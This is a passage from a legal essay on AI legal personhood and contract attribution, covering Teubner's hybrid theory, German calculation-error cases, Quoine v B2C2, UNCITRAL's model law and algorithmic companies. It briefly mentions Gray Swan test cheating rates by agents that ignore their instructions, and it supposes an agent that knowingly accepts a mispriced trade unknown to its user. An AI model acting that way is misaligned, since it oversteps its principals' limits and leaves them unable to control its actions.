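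Teubner's best argument is that, as a matter of equal treatment, a company should not be able to avoid liability by replacing an employee with software. Suppose a chair maker leaves delivery to a program, which sends a hotel's chairs to the wrong city, and the hotel spends €2,000 on hired ones. If a human dispatcher had made the mistake, the maker would have to pay under section 278 of the German Civil Code. Teubner argues that when a program makes the mistake, the maker avoids liability if it can show that it did nothing wrong itself.

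German law already has a name for the limited status he wants: *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. A company that its founders have not yet registered, for instance, can buy goods and hire staff, but only as far as its formation requires. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina, recommends the same status for software because full personality would lead to a "humanization trap". The law would then need a reason to deny software any particular right, such as worker protection, whereas with partial capacity it needs a reason to grant each one. Schirmer regards today's systems as sophisticated servants that need only the capacities of a servant.

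Neither proposal gives the program anything of its own, though the hybrid comes closer. In an English summary of the 2018 article, *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner suggests that the human-machine association could itself be the contracting party. The maker would then have sold its chairs to the hotel staff and their program as a unit. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, the revised German edition of their book, Beckers and Teubner (2024) propose full legal status for such associations, but only under future legislation. Someone would still have to pay the €8,000. The 2023 article would hold the people and companies behind a hybrid liable for its misconduct for as long as it has no assets, but leaves open how it would acquire any.

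Full personality for a program is even more distant, and Teubner called it premature in 2024. He wrote that it might become necessary if society came to treat algorithms as members with their own responsibilities, and he gave "autonomous digital entrepreneurship" as the kind of practice that was missing. A program that made and sold chairs for its own profit would presumably be an example.

### The German critics

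In September 2019 the German legal website Verfassungsblog published Teubner's post together with a sharp critique, Auer's *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019). Auer argues that the law can decide who is liable without deciding what the software is. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and being liable does not turn anything into a legal person. The law could likewise raise the standard of care for people who use software, or shift the burden of proof. Auer also doubts that there is a liability gap to close, because people ordinarily bear losses that are nobody's fault, and the involvement of a computer does not make this a scandal.

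The first of these points is hard to answer. Beckers and Teubner reply in effect that existing product liability leaves too many victims without compensation, that strict liability would make users pay even for lawful decisions, and that an agent must have some legal capacity before its principal can be liable for it. But their rule for the first risk has five conditions: a user delegates a task, the task requires autonomous decisions, the program acts wrongfully in a way no programmer could foresee or explain, this act breaches a duty of care, and it causes the damage. None of these conditions involves legal status, so a legislature could enact the rule without addressing personhood. Partial capacity is useful mainly to courts that want to reach the same result under existing law, which Beckers and Teubner read as requiring an agent with legal capacity.

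Auer accuses Teubner of circular reasoning about contracts. The law of agency presupposes that the agent makes a declaration of its own, so an analogy with agency can't prove that software makes one. In his post, Teubner had relied on the German Federal Court of Justice, which no longer requires a person to know that they are making a binding declaration. The court asks whether others may understand the person's conduct that way and whether the person should have realised this. Teubner says a program could contain the relevant social norms. His argument helps to show that "accepted at €80" can bind somebody, but not that the declaration is the program's rather than the hotel's, which is the point in dispute.

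Auer adds that the rules on agency exist to discourage agents from exceeding their authority, that the threat of liability cannot deter software, and that it would be simpler to program software to stay within its limits. The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests suggest that this is harder than it sounded in 2019. But that difficulty does not support the analogy with human agents, because the threat of damages would not deter a program that ignores its instructions either. In the scheme Teubner developed with Beckers, the incentive falls on the user, who chose to delegate.

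The remaining dispute is about communication. Auer thinks Teubner moves too quickly from the claim that algorithms communicate to the conclusion that they need a legal status. By that reasoning, plant and animal communities would also qualify, and Auer would rather give legal capacity to forests and ponds than to software. A day later, the sociologist Alfons Bora defended Teubner. *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (Bora 2019) argues that communication creates its own authors through words such as "I" and "you", whose reference changes with the speaker. If the maker's program writes "I can offer €80" and the hotel's replies "I accept", each has taken a turn as the speaker, and nobody needs to ask whether it has a will. But Bora disliked talk of degrees of autonomy, which implies a scale nobody has defined, and he did not think a network of programs becomes a collective actor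 just because the law needs somewhere to place responsibility.

Teubner's post appeared on the same day as Auer's, so it cannot be a reply. The closest thing to a reply is his 2024 remark that algorithms "remain mindless machines" but become members of society once people firmly establish the practice of attributing actions to them. This answers the complaint that he credits software with a mind, but not the objection about forests and ponds, which concerns the further step from social actor to legal person. In his theory, that step is never automatic, because the law sets its own conditions for admitting actors.

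## What contract, trust and company law have done with software

Long before software could negotiate contracts, lawyers had to explain why a passenger who used a ticket machine on a tram owed the fare. A contract normally needs two parties who each intend to be bound, and a ticket machine has no intentions. Teubner describes four solutions.

The boldest solution was the de facto contract, under which boarding the tram creates the obligation, whatever the passenger intends. In 1958 one critic called this the "nuclear bomb of legal thought". By Teubner's time most German lawyers preferred unjust enrichment, under which a passenger who has had the ride must pay for it even without a valid contract. Others argued from good faith that someone who boards while announcing that she won't pay cannot rely on the announcement, because her conduct contradicts it. The least conspicuous solution treats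 whatever the machine does as its owner's act, so the tram company makes the contract.

In Teubner's view, all four theories lower the mental requirements for making a contract, though less openly in some cases. He reads them as early legal recognition of actants and hybrids. That reading is only half convincing, because the de facto contract and the good-faith rule relax the requirements for the passenger, who does have a mind, and under all four theories she owes the fare to the tram company rather than the machine.

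### Contracts that no human has read

When two programs deal with each other, no person takes part on either side. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every American state has enacted, the programs can still form a contract, even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A hotel whose program has ordered 100 chairs therefore can't get out of the deal by showing that nobody at the hotel saw it. According to Teubner, the rule exists specifically to block that defence.

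The contract binds the hotel because the section refers to the electronic agents "of the parties", so the agents must not be parties themselves. In their official comment, the drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, which is a tool of the person who employs it. Similarly, the federal E-Sign Act of 2000 upholds an automated contract only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind.

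A program that is not a legal person cannot own the chairs or owe the €8,000, so the deal is enforceable only because the law attributes it to the hotel and the chair maker. Section 14 lets programs take part in forming contracts but gives them no rights under those contracts.

The word "agent" is misleading when applied to software. A human agent is a legal person, who can sue for an unpaid commission and may have to pay damages for exceeding her authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a standard summary of American law, excludes programs because an agent must be a person, and a program is an instrument of whoever uses it. This counts against Teubner's suggestion that computers might act as agents, at least in the United States.

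Teubner saw a dilemma in the new rules. Either programs can have intentions, as companies can, or the law is attributing to the hotel an act that nobody intended. American law avoids the dilemma by finding the hotel's intention in its decision to use the program. That is easier to accept for a program with preset rules than for one that learns. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but did not suggest that such a program would become a party to the contract.

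### When the program gets the price wrong

Attribution settles who the parties are, but not who bears the loss when a program makes a mistake. Teubner contrasts two German Federal Court of Justice rulings on this point.

The ruling of 1998 concerned a joinery business that bid for work on a public building and forgot to include transport and assembly in its price. According to Fleischer's comparative study of calculation errors, *Der Kalkulationsirrtum* (2001), it bid DM 305,000, while the other bids ranged from DM 312,000 to DM 476,000. The business blamed a computer error and asked the building office to disregard its bid, in a letter reproduced in Rüfner's lecture slides, *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I* (2008). The office awarded it the contract anyway and sued for damages when the business refused to do the work. The court held the business liable in principle.

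The other case, from 2005, began when an employee of an online shop entered a price of €2,650 for a notebook computer. According to Ackermann (2013), faulty software transferred the price to the website as €245. A customer ordered the notebook, the shop's system automatically sent a message that amounted to an acceptance, and the notebook arrived with an invoice for €245. This time the court let the seller rescind the contract.

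German law distinguishes between miscalculating a price and misstating it. The joinery business stated the figure it intended, though that figure was wrong. The shop never meant to ask for €245, and the court treated the software fault like a slip of the pen. Teubner, citing another critic, sees no evident reason to divide the risk of software defects this way, but German judges seem comfortable with the distinction. OLG Stuttgart (2024), a regional appeal court, followed both rulings in holding that miscalculating unit prices for a tender gives no right to rescind.

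How a court classifies a program's error can depend on how it views the program. If the program is only the owner's property, a malfunction counts as a calculation error and the owner remains bound by the contract. If it resembles a messenger, who only delivers someone else's declaration, a garbled message is a transmission error. If it resembles an agent, the court has to ask whether the program itself was mistaken. Teubner thinks that question could make sense, at least where software combines contract terms with separate information about the facts.

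Suppose the chair maker's program quotes €8 a chair instead of €80. If the program left out the cost of timber, the maker will probably have to sell 100 chairs for €800. If it calculated €80 and the connection dropped a zero, the maker can rescind. But the notebook case was easy in one respect, because an employee had chosen the correct price. Where a program sets its own prices, there may be no human figure to compare the wrong one with.

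Ackermann points out that even in the notebook case, probably nobody at the shop had any belief about the price when the automatic acceptance went out. The court said the earlier error "continued to have effect". Ackermann regards this as disguised attribution, but defends the result because a business that divides a task among several people and machines should be no better or worse off than one person doing it alone. On either account, the court looked for a mistake by a human, not by the software.

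### Whose knowledge counts

A mistake can also matter because the other side knew about it and took advantage. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this issue in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market supplied with buyers and sellers. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, so the program could no longer read prices on other exchanges.

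Maxime Boonen, the director of the trading firm B2C2, had programmed its software with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that it would have a price to use even in an empty market. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's platform calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate.

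Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about, but no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. Because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, the majority looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the relevant period ran from the programming until the contract. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the offer, and had acted to exploit this. He had not, so Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

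Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have let a court set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. It would not have mattered when that person learned of them. Neither his approach nor the majority's treats the software as having knowledge of its own.

The majority's approach fits a current AI agent less well. Such an agent might detect that a price is 250 times the market rate and accept it anyway, without its user or developers knowing about the trade. A court that looked only at what the programmers knew would find no knowledge of the price. It could instead attribute to the user what the program detected, much as it attributes an employee's knowledge to a company, without treating the program as a person.

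### The law in 2026

International drafters have taken the same approach to attribution. On 4 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system, and an unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this. Article 8 limits this rule where the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect what the system did, which would have given Quoine's customers an argument close to Mance's.

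Trust law has no equivalent of section 14. The Uniform Trust Code, which most American states have enacted, requires a transfer of property to another "person" as trustee. It defines a person as an individual, a corporation, a government, one of several other listed bodies, or any other legal or commercial entity. A program is none of these unless some other law makes it an entity. If a settlor names a program as trustee, a court can appoint somebody else, because a trust does not fail for lack of a trustee.

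Another change in trust law is more favourable to Solum. In 1992 he found no authority for a limited-purpose trustee. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2017, now law in a number of states, a settlor can give investment decisions to a "trust director" while the trustee holds title and carries out instructions. The trustee must refuse only if obeying would be wilful misconduct. This is close to the low-discretion job Solum had in mind, so it weakens the objection that every trustee must be able to run any trust. But both the trustee and the director must still be persons.

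At least three states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI in 2024. The lists of excluded entities suggest that legislators were at least as worried about the rights-of-nature movement, which Stone inspired, as about software. All three states have also enacted section 14, so programs there can form contracts but cannot be parties to them. A more specific bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar an AI from holding title to property or serving as a company director.

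The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, but the Commission never proposed it as law. In 2019 an expert group advised the Commission that liability law did not need it, and in October 2020 the Parliament resolved that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU has instead adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, victims claim compensation from the manufacturer or another business in the supply chain.

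### A company run by software

Companies may offer a way around these obstacles, because they already have the legal capacity that programs lack. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described how this could work in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). Someone forms a limited liability company, an American type of company with flexible rules, and is its only member. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then transfers the program and some money to the company and withdraws. The company is now a legal person with no human owner, and software makes its decisions.

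If such a company ordered the 100 chairs, it would own them and owe the €8,000. The program would own nothing and would be the company's property, but its decisions would have almost the same effect as if it had legal capacity.

It is doubtful that the last step works. Company statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern reads the uniform act on these companies as letting the operating agreement override this rule. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), replies that legislators never meant to create companies without owners and that courts would not read the statutes that way. The method also fails for an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must be natural persons.

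Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) objects instead that such companies would appeal to criminals because there would be nobody to punish. There is also the practical problem that, once the founder has left, no member remains to go to court if the software malfunctions or the company ignores its own operating agreement.

A less radical version keeps a human member who agrees to follow the program. This is much safer legally, but the member can usually change the agreement, which puts the program back in the position of Solum's trusted adviser. Wyoming went somewhat further in 2021 by allowing certain companies to be managed by software, as long as people could still update the code.

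### What the record proves

*Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010), by Bert-Jaap Koops, Mireille Hildebrandt and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle, is one of the earliest detailed arguments that attribution would not always be enough. They thought courts could manage in the short term by interpreting and extending existing law. As programs came to act at a greater distance from the people behind them, a limited personhood combined with strict liability might become necessary. They reserved full personhood for a more distant future in which machines might be conscious of themselves.

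The law is still at their first stage, and in *From Slaves to Synths?* Chesterman (2026) sees no good reason to move beyond it yet. Statutes like the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already let programs take part in commerce. When an algorithm makes an error, he argues, the law treats it as an extension of its user, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. He also rejects the comparison with companies, because a company's decisions can be traced to human beings, whereas even the makers of an AI system may be unable to explain what it does. If AI systems ever need a corporate structure, he would apply the rules that already bind companies.

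Chesterman's conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with a pen, which is a poor one for software that chooses the supplier and the price. Employers have to honour the contracts their employees make on the company's behalf, even though employees make choices too.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, defend the other side. The law distinguishes subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which do not, and it normally attributes what an object does to a subject. They argue that this works best when people can predict and control the object, and that more autonomous systems will push courts into convoluted and conflicting rulings. One of their examples is a person who wants to leave an inheritance to a companion robot. Existing law can partly deal with this, since many states allow a trust for a purpose such as maintaining a machine,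 with a human trustee holding the money. But it does not provide for a robot that is supposed to decide how to spend the money.

Alexander and colleagues accept that the law may be able to handle today's cases by treating AI as an object, so they disagree with Chesterman mainly about what will happen as systems become more autonomous. They also warn against treating personhood as one thing. The law creates companies and can abolish them, but it recognises humans as persons because of what they are.

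Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the most direct case for contract and property rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024. They argue that an AI with goals of its own would have more reason to cooperate with people if it could own things and enforce bargains, because it would then have something to lose. Attributing the AI's acts to a user does not answer this argument, which concerns the AI's incentives rather than compensation. The argument depends on the AI having stable goals that trade can serve and believing that courts would enforce a bargain against a human.

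Legal practice shows that today's automated commerce can function without AI personhood, since B2C2's software made 13 binding trades while having no rights. The law has also treated ships, companies and idols as persons, so legislators and judges could do the same for AI systems. Solum warned that whether they should is a separate question. Existing practice also cannot settle a dispute about systems that have not yet come before the courts.

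The record is also one-sided, because only people and organisations could sue. If an AI had an interest that deserved protection, it could not have brought a case, and the law reports would look the same. In 1858 a court denied slaves in Virginia the choice of freedom, though they obviously had such an interest. Chesterman rightly warns against equating AI with enslaved people, who could suffer and whose humanity was never in real doubt. Their case still shows why the absence of successful claims is poor evidence that nobody has an interest that deserves protection.
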